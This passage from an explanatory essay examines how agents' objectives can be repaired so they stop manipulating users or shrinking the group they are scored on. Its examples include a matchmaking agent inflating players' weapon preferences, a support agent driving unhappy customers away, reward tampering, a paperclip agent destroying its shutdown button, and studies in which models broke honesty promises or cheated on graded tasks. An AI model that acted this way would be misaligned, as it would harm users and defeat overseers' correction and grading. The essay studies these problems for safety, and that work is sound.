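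The rolling list also gives the agent a reason to influence who arrives. If the agent attracted 25 healthy newcomers with a quality of life of 0.90, the average would rise from 0.58 to about 0.64. The hospital could leave admissions to family doctors whom the agent can't influence. Otherwise it would have to score the agent on the patients who would have arrived under the default, including some who never came.

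## A game company that matches players to sell items

Experiments can't determine every path-specific effect, even when the causal graph is correct. A software agent often has to learn its causal model from data, and if it learns the wrong one, it may keep doing what the repaired objective was meant to discourage. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of an online game in which an agent picks opponents for new players. The company scores the agent on how much those players then spend on weapons.

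The agent can match a newcomer with a far better player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, credits the weapon with the win and buys one. Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent filing for this tactic. The company could discourage it by scoring the agent on what the newcomer would have spent if the match had not changed their *ranking* of the weapons, meaning how good they believe each one to be. Carey and colleagues had proposed the same fix for recommenders that change their users' opinions.

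### Two swords

Suppose the shop sells a plain longsword for €5 and a flaming sword for €20. Newcomers know that the two are equally good in play. A newcomer who loses to the flaming sword comes to overrate it and pays €20, while one who loses to the longsword still considers the two equal and pays €5. An agent scored on actual spending therefore matches newcomers with opponents who have flaming swords.

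Under the repair, the agent predicts what each newcomer would buy with the original ranking. The prediction is the cheaper sword in both matches, so both score €5. The agent gains nothing by choosing the match with the flaming sword, but it could still choose it because the scores are tied.

The repair resets the ranking but keeps all the other effects of the match, including what the newcomer has learned about playing. With two swords, keeping that learning makes no difference, because either opponent teaches the newcomer how to use a sword.

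### A sword and a mace

Now suppose the company sells a flaming mace instead of the flaming sword, also for €20 and no better than the longsword. A newcomer who loses to the mace overrates it, as before, but also learns something about how to fight with one. To score this match, the agent has to predict the spending of a player who has learned about maces but still ranks the two weapons equally. The data include no such player, because skill and ranking always change together.

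Two models fit the data perfectly. In one, ranking determines what people buy. In the other, skill does.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill learned | Ranking | Actual spending | Repaired score if ranking matters | Repaired score if skill matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword | unchanged | €5 | €5 | €5 |
| Mace | mace | inflated | €20 | €5 | **€20** |

An agent that has learned the second model goes on matching newcomers with mace-carriers, as if the company had never changed the objective. Skill has become a *proxy* for ranking. It carries the same information, so the agent can predict spending without using the ranking. When Carey and colleagues proposed the repair, they warned that the absence of an incentive on one variable is meaningful in practice only if no other variable can serve as a proxy for it.

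More data of the same kind wouldn't help. In a real game a few players would break the pattern, but they might be unusual in other ways. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful a weapon is and buys the mace for its looks. Suppose that of 10,000 newcomers who face a mace, ten keep their original ranking, and six of those ten are collectors who buy the mace anyway. The repair would then use an estimated spending of 0.6 × €20 + 0.4 × €5 = €14 for newcomers who face a mace but keep their original ranking. Because of those six collectors, the agent would match everybody with mace-carriers.

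Such errors also tend to favour the old behaviour. If manipulation used to raise spending, whatever usually accompanies manipulation also correlates with high spending. Resetting the ranking may weaken that correlation, but Armstrong and Gorman see no general reason for it to disappear.

The company could try to create the missing cases. After some of the mace matches, it could give the loser statistics that prove the two weapons win equally often. If this restores the ranking without erasing the skill, and spending drops to €5, then spending depended on the ranking rather than the skill.

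### Side effect or manipulation

Tom Everitt, who had helped develop the original repair, replied in the comments. He agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still change it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. He wrote that the incentive captures the agent's instrumental goals, and that he and his co-authors had renamed it the *instrumental* control incentive to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the protected variable. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

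Both descriptions fit the mace example. The agent's model gives it no reason to change the ranking, so by the formal definition the change is a side effect. But the agent picks the mace because mace matches raise spending, and if ranking is what really matters, they do so by inflating the ranking. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a problem of stability, since an agent may systematically influence a delicate state that shares information with the utility, even without an incentive to do so. This makes stability harder to rely on, because a person's opinion of a weapon might withstand any number of random matches but not an agent that keeps choosing the one match that distorts it.

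Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar designs, was more favourable to the repair and gave an example in which it works. A recommender shows a user five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Each cat post has a 50 percent chance of a click. The first panda post has only a 40 percent chance, but anyone who clicks on it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on the rest. Pandas therefore get 2 clicks on average and cats about 1. An agent that holds the user's opinions fixed gives every panda post a 40 percent chance and expects about 0.7 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats.

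Holtman also objected to how Armstrong and Gorman had drawn the game. Their diagram has no direct arrow from the match to spending, which implies that a match affects spending only through ranking and skill. But a newcomer whose opponent steals everything they own will also buy some items as a direct result. Holtman's version includes that arrow and holds both skill and ranking fixed, so the mace match no longer looks better than the sword match. Other routes remain, but each one the designer closes leaves the agent less able to raise spending. Holtman remarked that a designer who wanted to close them all could more easily pick opponents at random.

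Holtman raised a practical difficulty that is less serious for membership than for opinions. A recommender has to estimate a person's original opinions from clicks, usually pooled across many users, and the pooling makes it harder to distinguish opinions before the recommendations from opinions after them. A company doesn't have to estimate membership this way, because it can record who its customers are today.

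### A usage log that goes silent

Proxies for membership are easy to find. For example, the software company that has eight customers with satisfaction 0.8 and two with 0.3 might keep a log of who uses the product. A customer's activity in the log stops exactly when that customer leaves. The support agent learns to predict the monthly average from past records. Two models again fit those records, one that averages satisfaction over members and one that averages it over people active in the log, because these have always been the same people.

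The company then corrects the objective by holding membership at the original ten customers. If the agent discourages the two unhappy customers, the model that uses membership still includes all ten and predicts 0.70, while the model that uses the log includes only the eight active users and predicts 0.80. Both models predict 0.75 if the agent helps the two customers, so the agent helps them if it has the first model but still discourages them if it has the second.

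The second model contains two mistakes, and it needs both of them to defeat the repair.

```
actual:   decision ----->  membership  ----->  score
                           membership  ----->  usage log

learned:  decision --X-->  membership
          decision ----->  usage log   ----->  score
```

It treats the log as a cause of the score but leaves out the arrow from membership to the log. With that arrow, holding membership at ten would have made the two missing customers active in the log again, and the prediction would have been 0.70.

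The game company has to learn why people spend money, because nobody wrote the rule. The software company wrote the rule for its own score, so it can give the agent the formula and a list of names instead of letting the agent guess from records. The log then no longer matters, but the agent may be able to change the list.

### Three ways to change who is counted

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways for an agent to interfere with its reward instead of doing its task. In its example, an agent on a grid earns reward for pushing diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can step on a tile that makes rocks count as well, which changes the reward function. In another, it can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera, which changes the function's input.

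So the support agent has three ways to drop the two unhappy customers from the average. It can change the world by sending them to a rival, so that they really leave. It can mark their accounts as closed while they go on using the product, much as Florida's schools could move a pupil into an exempt category without the pupil leaving. Or it can change the counting rule, for instance to include only people who opened the product this week, when those two did not.

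```
decision ---> who is a customer ---> account records ---> list of names ---> score

decision ---> account records

decision ---> counting rule ---> list of names
```

Without a repair, each of the three leaves eight names and scores 0.80. The table gives the scores when the designer holds one variable at its default value.

| Variable held at its default | Customers leave | Records altered | Rule altered |
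|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a customer | 0.70 | **0.80** | **0.80** |
| Account records | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.80** |
| Counting rule | **0.80** | **0.80** | 0.70 |
| List of names | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Helping scores 0.75 in every row, but only in the last row is it the best action regardless of which of the three ways of changing the group is available to the agent. A designer who thinks of membership as a fact about people will naturally protect the first variable, which leaves the other two ways available. All three affect the score by changing the list used to compute it, so the designer should hold that list fixed. In practice, this means saving a copy of the names before the agent acts, somewhere the agent can't write.

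An audit trail is a weaker safeguard. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues consider reward functions based on the agent's whole history, which can therefore withhold reward for falsified input. Such a function could detect the closed accounts, but it can't penalize the agent for replacing the function itself, because the replacement would then calculate the reward. A fixed list also doesn't protect the satisfaction figures next to the names, which the agent could edit in the same way as the account records.

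### An arrow the diagram leaves out

The score can depend on who leaves even when the list of players stays fixed. *Discovering Agents* (2022) found a similar gap in the repair for recommenders, which rewards predicted clicks. The diagram shows no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward. But if engineers trained the click predictor on past users, as they commonly do, people's reactions to recommendations have shaped the predictor and, through it, the recommender's policy. The same diagram also describes a system whose predictor doesn't depend on those reactions, so a designer can't tell from the diagram alone which system they have.

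To fix this, the paper gives every variable a second node for its *mechanism*, the rule by which it responds to its causes, and draws arrows between mechanisms as well. Ordinary incentive analysis is reliable only if no arrow leads into the mechanism of any variable other than the agent's decisions. Here an arrow leads from the mechanism for the user's opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, so the analysis fails.

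The software company could make the same mistake. Suppose it keeps the ten original names but can't survey people who have left, so it estimates their satisfaction with a model that it retrains on current customers. After the agent discourages the two unhappy customers from staying, everyone in the training data has a satisfaction of 0.8. The model therefore predicts 0.8 for the two who left, and the score is 0.80. Discouraging unhappy customers still raises the score as much as before, even though the diagram with a fixed list has no path through membership.

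### Searching for missing arrows and proxies

*Causal discovery* is the attempt to infer a causal graph from data. Many methods assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent in the data only where the graph implies they should be. The silent log breaks this assumption because anyone who knows the log already knows who is a member. Once the log is known, membership adds nothing to a prediction of the score, so an algorithm may delete the true arrow between membership and the score.

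*From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) describes a general pattern of this kind, in which a variable fully determined by its cause looks independent of its own effects once the cause is known. This almost never happens in randomly drawn models, but real systems contain many variables that copy others. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests discovery methods on data that violate their assumptions, doesn't yet include deterministic relationships, so good results on it are little evidence of how a method would handle the silent log.

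Faithfulness also fails when two effects cancel, as *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) illustrates with a linear model. Suppose the agent gives the ten customers worse answers, so that the eight happy ones fall from 0.8 to 0.7 and the two unhappy ones leave. The average is then 0.70, the same as if the agent had done nothing. A search for actions that change the score would miss this one, even though it drove two people away. With limited data, effects that nearly cancel are just as hard to detect.

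Unusual events can expose errors that routine data hide. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, developed tests that can reject a graph on the evidence of a single one. Their principle is that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a rival's free offer takes away an exceptional number of customers in one month, and the log goes quiet to a degree that would happen only once in 1,000 months given the agent's ordinary behaviour. The graph that the log-reading agent learned has no arrow from membership to the log, so it can't explain the silence. One of the tests takes the most surprising of the $L$ variables where the disturbance did not begin. If that variable has probability $q$ of being at least so extreme given its supposed causes, the test's p-value is

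$$1 - (1 - q)^L.$$

With $q = 0.001$ and three such variables, this is about 0.003, which is strong evidence against the graph. The test doesn't identify which arrow is wrong. To use it, the company must know where the disturbance began, or at least the maximum number of places where it could have begun. If the company chooses a month because its log looks strange, it shouldn't then use that log as evidence.

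Deliberate experiments are more direct. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* fixes every variable except two, varies one of them and checks whether the other responds. The company could switch off logging for a few customers who stay. If their satisfaction still counts, the log doesn't affect the score. The opposite experiment, keeping the log active for someone who has left, would require fake log entries. No series of experiments is certain to find every error. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) explains that an experiment can prove a diagram wrong, but a diagram's claims cover every system that fits it, and experiments run only in the one system that exists.

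The company could also inspect the agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover a capable agent's predictions from its behaviour, but those predictions do not always show whether one variable causes another, so they might not reveal whether the support agent relies on membership or on the log. The paper also cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. Training the agent on some months in which the logging system fails would at least give it a reason to distinguish membership from the log.

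### Choosing the variables

All these methods assume that someone has already chosen the variables. Farquhar and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to using path-specific objectives, since it is often unclear how to divide reality into nodes. *Causal representation learning* tries to find suitable variables automatically in raw data such as images. Progress is hard to measure because a test needs a system whose true variables are known. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides detailed simulations for such tests.

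In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and some sensors. The true variables were the three colour settings and the two filter angles. They tried one method from each of three families, and none recovered the variables consistently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one method scored 0.89 on simulated images of the tunnel and 0.29 on real ones. Another failed to recover a filter's angle even though its input included an almost perfect sensor measurement of that angle. "Still a customer" is much vaguer than the angle of a filter, so a company shouldn't expect current methods to find it in raw usage data.

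More simply, a designer can treat variables that are nearly copies of one another as a single variable. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) studies groups of this kind, such as temperatures at neighbouring points on a map. Faithfulness may fail inside a group and still hold between groups. The software company could combine membership, the usage log and the monthly invoices into one variable and hold it all at the baseline, so that no part could stand in for another.

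The drawback depends on what else the group contains. A log that records only whether somebody is present can go into the group without any loss. If the log also records which features people use, holding it fixed would hide some of the good the agent does by teaching them new ones. The game company has this problem with skill and ranking, because once it holds both fixed, the agent gets no credit for a match that makes someone a better player.

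## An agent told to ignore one effect of its actions

The repair failed for the support agent that relied on the usage log because the agent had learned the wrong causal model. A more capable agent would learn that a customer's log entries stop when the customer leaves, and it might also predict its own later decisions. But it would have to plan as if its actions had no effect on membership while knowing that they do, which can lead to odd behaviour even in very small examples.

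### The paperclip game

Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah described one such example in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). An agent makes paperclips, and people can shut it down with a button. Its score is the number of paperclips unless someone presses the button, in which case it scores only for shutting down. The designer wants the agent to maximise its score but to ignore any effect it has on the score through the button.

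| Action | What the button does | Score with button up | Score with button down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | stays up | **0** | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | goes down | 0 | **5** |
| Make 10 paperclips | goes down, because people react | 10 | **0** |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | stays up | **9** | 0 |

The bold figures are what the agent really gets. An ordinary agent destroys the button and scores 9.

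Taylor and Olah's rule first works out where the button ends up under the agent's own policy. It then holds the button there and checks whether some other action would have scored higher. A policy is optimal if none would. Writing $d$ for the policy, $a$ for an action and $b$ for the button's position, an optimal policy uses only actions that maximise

$$v_d(a) = \sum_b P(b \mid \mathrm{do}(d))\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(a), \mathrm{do}(b)],$$

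where "do" marks an intervention.

No single action is the best choice given the button position it leads to. If the agent destroys the button, the button stays up, and the agent could have made 10 paperclips instead of 9. If it makes 10 paperclips, the button goes down, and it could have scored 10 by shutting down at once. If it shuts down at once, the button stays up, and making 10 paperclips would have been better. If it presses the button, it scores 5, but with the button down it could have scored 10 by shutting down at once.

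A random policy does pass. If the button goes down with probability $p$, the four actions score $10p$, $5p$, $10(1-p)$ and $9(1-p)$. At $p = 1/2$, shutting down at once and making 10 paperclips both score 5, more than the other two. An agent that chooses evenly between them makes the button go down half the time, which matches the assumed probability. By a fixed-point theorem, every game of this kind has such a policy, though it may be hard to compute.

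The agent no longer gains by destroying the button. But it gets the 5 points only in the calculation, which pairs each action with a separately drawn button position. In reality, the button stays up whenever the agent shuts down and goes down whenever it makes paperclips, so the agent always scores 0.

### The agent's own policy or a fixed default

A path-specific objective would score each action as if the button were where a default action leaves it. If the default is to shut down at once, the button counts as up and making 10 paperclips is best. If the default is to make 10 paperclips, the button counts as down and shutting down is best. There is always a single best action, so the agent never has to randomise. In this game, however, each of those choices moves the real button to the opposite of the assumed position, and the real score is again 0.

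The two rules usually agree for the software company's ten customers, because helping everyone is the best of the four actions whichever list the company holds fixed. They can disagree when the best action depends on the list. Suppose the agent has time to help only one group. It can raise each of the eight happy customers by 0.05, and the two unhappy ones leave, or it can raise each of the two unhappy ones by 0.25, and everyone stays.

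| Names held fixed | Attend to the happy eight | Attend to the unhappy two |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.74 | **0.75** |
| The eight who stay if the two are neglected | **0.85** | 0.80 |

With "do nothing" as the default, all ten names count and the agent attends to the unhappy two. Under Taylor and Olah's rule, attending to them is self-consistent, but so is neglecting them. If the agent neglects them, they leave, and neglect is the right choice for the list of eight that remains. An ordinary agent would also neglect them, scoring 0.85. A rule that bases membership on the agent's own policy can therefore allow the behaviour it was meant to discourage.

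The rule can also make an agent ignore useful evidence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the button goes down, and the agent sees the coin before making one item. A paperclip is worth 3 only if the button goes down, and a staple is worth 2 only if it stays up. Matching the item to the coin scores 2.5 on average. But the rule draws the button's position separately, so the agent's calculation treats the coin and the button as unrelated. In that calculation, always making paperclips scores 1.5 and matching the coin scores 1.25, so the agent ignores the coin.

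A nested counterfactual avoids this by replaying the same coin flip under the default action. But experiments can't always determine such a quantity, as in the example of the patients who died before they were measured. Taylor and Olah's score needs only quantities that experiments could measure: how often the button goes down under the policy, and how well each action does with the button set each way. For membership, that would mean scoring the agent on a random list drawn from the right distribution instead of on the particular people who would have stayed.

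### Armstrong's separate distribution

Stuart Armstrong answered with a simpler rule in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016). Given background evidence $e$, the agent maximises

$$\sum_b P(b \mid e)\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, b, e],$$

in which the button's position no longer depends on the action. The probability $P(b \mid e)$ still requires some assumption about how the agent behaves, so the designer supplies a second distribution over actions, which the agent doesn't optimise. This cuts the arrow from action to button, much as a path-specific objective does, but the default can be random. If the designer assumes that all four actions are equally likely, the button goes down half the time, and the agent can choose either to shut down or to make 10 paperclips.

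Armstrong suspected that an arbitrary second distribution might lead to odd behaviour, and a comment under the post gave an example. If people would not press the button when the agent acts at random, an agent that assumes it acts at random is sure that nobody will press it. It therefore puts no effort into checking the button, even when its real behaviour makes a press likely. A support agent with an outdated list could similarly keep preparing answers for customers who left months ago.

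Another comment, written three years later, described a more serious flaw. The agent enters a lottery and arranges for someone to press the button if it loses. Whenever the calculation assumes the button is up, the agent must have won.

The same trick works with customers. Suppose an upgrade has a 1 percent chance of raising everyone's satisfaction to 1. If it fails, satisfaction stays the same but the agent closes the two unhappy customers' accounts. All ten customers stay only if the upgrade works, so Armstrong's formula gives it a score of 1. The formula wrongly conditions on membership, the blocked variable, instead of intervening on it. The path-specific score sets membership to all ten without treating their presence as evidence that the upgrade worked. It gives the upgrade 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.70, or about 0.70, which is still below the 0.75 for helping.

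### Planning in a different world

In these examples, the agent plans using assumptions that differ from what will happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes that difference an explicit part of the design of hypothetical systems with artificial general intelligence. Machine learning builds a model of a world that differs from the real one in chosen ways. The agent finds the best action in that planning world and then takes that action in the real one.

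For the software company, a predictive model would forecast that the two unhappy customers leave if the agent recommends the rival. The planning model would be identical except that all ten customers stay whatever the agent does. The agent uses the planning model to choose its actions, so it helps the two unhappy customers. It can still use the predictive model to update records, estimate next month's workload or warn the company about departures.

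Holtman applies the approach to an emergency stop button and to a terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function. The terminal design reduces the agent's incentive to manipulate those people. Carey and colleagues proposed repairing a recommender by scoring posts according to the user's original opinions, which also makes the recommender plan in an altered world. Their version covered a single decision, whereas Holtman's agents make many.

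### Later decisions that don't follow the plan

An agent that makes many decisions must assume something about what it will do later. Taylor and Olah tried a ten-step version of their game. At each step, the agent can make a paperclip, shut down permanently, press the button or destroy it. After the agent has made eight paperclips, people press the button unless the agent has destroyed it. The score is the number of paperclips if the button is never pressed, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if the button is pressed.

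The suggested policy is to make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shut down. People then press the button half the time, and the calculation gives 5 points. But the agent can see the button, so if people still pressed it half the time, the agent would do better to make eight paperclips, look, and shut down only if the button is down. It would get 10 points half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 6. The suggested policy fails because it relies on the agent shutting down without looking. A policy that does satisfy the rule is a random choice between two plans. With probability 5/9, the agent makes paperclips until the button goes down, and otherwise it shuts down at once. This policy scores about 5.6 in the calculation and about 1.1 in reality.

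Taylor and Olah looked for a different rule that would stop the agent from making more paperclips after a press. They couldn't find one that was *reflectively stable*, meaning that an agent following it would not want to replace it.

The support agent can have this problem if the company redraws its list every month. Suppose a price rise in the first month will drive away the two unhappy customers, and that in the second month the agent can again attend to only one group. Its first-month plan holds all ten names fixed. If it predicts its later behaviour correctly, it expects to attend to the eight happy customers, since only their names will count by then. That scores 0.74 on the present list of ten, while attending to the two unhappy customers would score 0.75. The agent therefore has a small reason to stop the company from redrawing the list.

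The strict form of the path-specific objective avoids this conflict. In its altered model, the agent's later self also sees ten names and attends to the two unhappy people. But the plan then relies on a decision that the agent will never make, and the agent might spend the first month preparing for that decision.

The best solution is to keep one saved list for the whole scoring period so that early and late decisions serve the same objective, despite the drawbacks for newcomers. A stricter option is to give each decision no credit for anything that happens later. This would remove the agent's reason to constrain its later decisions, but also its reason to make useful long-term plans.

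### Knowing about the blocked effect

An agent with an accurate model of the world will probably know that bad answers drive people away. If the repair depended on hiding this from the agent, it would become less reliable as agents improved. Two theorems help show what capable agents must know.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes. They measure performance by *regret*, which is how far the agent's expected utility falls below the best available. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, the optimal policies across a large enough set of changes determine the causal graph and probabilities of every variable that affects utility. If the policies are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

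The proof varies the environment until the agent's best decision switches, because the switching point gives information about probabilities. A similar inference is possible in the invented help line example. Closing the line scores $6 + 2p$, where $p$ is the chance that a rival covers Emil's address, and keeping it open scores 7. An observer who knew the scores of 6 and 7 and saw the agent switch at $p = 1/2$ could infer that Emil's departure adds 2 points after a closure.

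However, the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects its utility, as when a program predicts a label that it can't influence. Membership problems violate this assumption, because the decision changes the group and the group affects the score. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes that extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

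The theorem also applies only to variables that affect utility. If a saved list and the planning model remove every effect of real membership on the repaired score, an agent could maximise that score without learning who leaves. It would be more likely to learn who leaves if it had other tasks, such as forecasting revenue.

*General agents contain world models* concerns agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. It assumes that an agent achieves each goal of up to $n$ successive steps with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible probability. An observer can offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues, which indicates which is likelier to succeed. Enough such choices reveal the probability $P$ that an action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

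$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose a type of message makes a customer leave 20 percent of the time, and $\delta$ is 0.1. The error is at most about 8.5 percentage points for goals of 50 steps, and at most about 2.7 for goals of 500 steps. If the message drives away only one customer in 200, the error for 50 steps can be at most about 1.5 percentage points, which is three times the probability itself. An agent could therefore be very capable and still be badly wrong about rare departures. For agents that pursue only immediate results, the paper proves that even optimal behaviour need not reveal any of these probabilities.

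The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of the environment, which a support agent can't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state. But according to the 2025 paper, its theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

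Neither theorem implies that an agent values everything it can predict. The support agent may know that recommending the rival will remove two people, and still score 0.70 for doing so and 0.75 for helping. The repair changes what the agent gains from a departure. It doesn't require the agent to be unaware of departures or their effects, and would often work worse if it were. For example, when departures shorten the queue for everyone else, the agent has to understand that effect to leave it out of the score.

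Richens and Everitt therefore present their theorem as support for causal approaches to safety, whose critics doubt that anyone can learn the required models. If a robust agent must have learned such a model, designers might be able to extract and use it. The limits on nested counterfactuals would still apply, because the extracted model gives only the probabilities of outcomes under each intervention.

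Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any objective defined on the model's variables. An agent could use the same model to maximise either the repaired score or the old average, so a designer also has to know which one the trained agent maximises.

### The goal that training produces

More than one goal can lead an agent to score well on a path-specific objective in training. An agent might help all ten customers because it has learned to serve them, or because it has learned to do whatever its grader rewards. Either agent would score 0.75 during training. But if the second agent believed that the company had returned to averaging over current customers, it might start recommending the rival.

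Højmark and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI tested for this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They used the invented documents described earlier to give the grader and another authority conflicting preferences, then swapped those preferences. Describing only one authority had not worked, because models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing.

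They checked the method on three models they had trained to please a grader, users or a developer. In a test with short programming tasks, it identified the right one each time. They also applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader generally grew during the run.

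In another test, completing a task required the model to break an explicit promise of honesty. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Behaviour can therefore depend heavily on what a model thinks its grader rewards. These results come from coding tasks and from models that had not received safety training, so they don't show how a finished support agent would behave.

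Incentive analysis may predict a reward-seeking agent unusually well, because such an agent responds to its score. It would also respond to a repaired score, as long as it believed the grader was using it. The danger is greater when the agent expects no grading or expects the grader to use a different rule.

Several researchers are studying when training favours reward-seeking. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* draws a causal graph of the training process to trace how a way of thinking gains influence through the behaviour it causes. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking starts rare but can be useful in many environments. As training becomes more varied, reward-seeking can come to dominate, because a habit that works in only one environment gets less reinforcement. This matters for a company that trains one agent on many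 tasks, only one of which uses the repaired customer score.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They argue that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits before they can design interventions that target them.

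A trait can also spread without earning any reward of its own. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracks this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In a simple form, the change in a trait's average level $T$ over one round of selection is

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(w, s),$$

where $s$ records whether an answer has the trait and $w$ is the weight that selection gives the answer, scaled to average 1.

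Suppose half of the support agent's answers are brief and half are long. It mentions the rival in 30 percent of the brief answers and 10 percent of the long ones, which is 20 percent overall. Customers prefer brief answers, so training raises the share of brief answers to 80 percent. Mentions of the rival then rise to 26 percent, even though the repaired score gives no credit for departures. The covariance is 0.06, which equals the rise of 6 percentage points. In the paper's simulations, the equation closely matched the actual changes, and a trait that no answer displayed at the start couldn't spread. A company could therefore reduce this risk by removing answers that mention the rival before training on the score.

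The best reply to the wider worry is that things other than the score can shape an agent's goals. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a method of training a model on documents that explain its intended values before showing it examples of the behaviour. In one experiment, two identical models learned the same preferences among cheeses, but the earlier documents attributed those preferences to pro-American values for one model and to affordability for the other. Each model then applied its explanation to unrelated subjects. In a safety test, the method reduced one model's rate of harmful behaviour from 54 to 7 percent.

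Rewarding good behaviour directly may also help. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a model that received a little extra reinforcement learning on traits such as honesty and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some in fields the extra training had not covered.

Other evidence suggests that what a model learns from graded tasks can stay confined to them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of its model Claude on badly flawed tasks. The model learned to cheat on graded work, but it behaved worse than the ordinary version on other requests only when they also looked like graded tasks. Good behaviour learned from a repaired score might likewise be limited to graded tasks, so the company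 should also test its agent on conversations that don't look graded.

Before training the agent on the score, the company could give it documents explaining that people who leave still count because the company cares what happens to them. The lesson might not survive the later training, which for a support agent would probably be reinforcement learning. The researchers who taught models the reasons for their values had not tested whether the effects of their method last through that kind of training.
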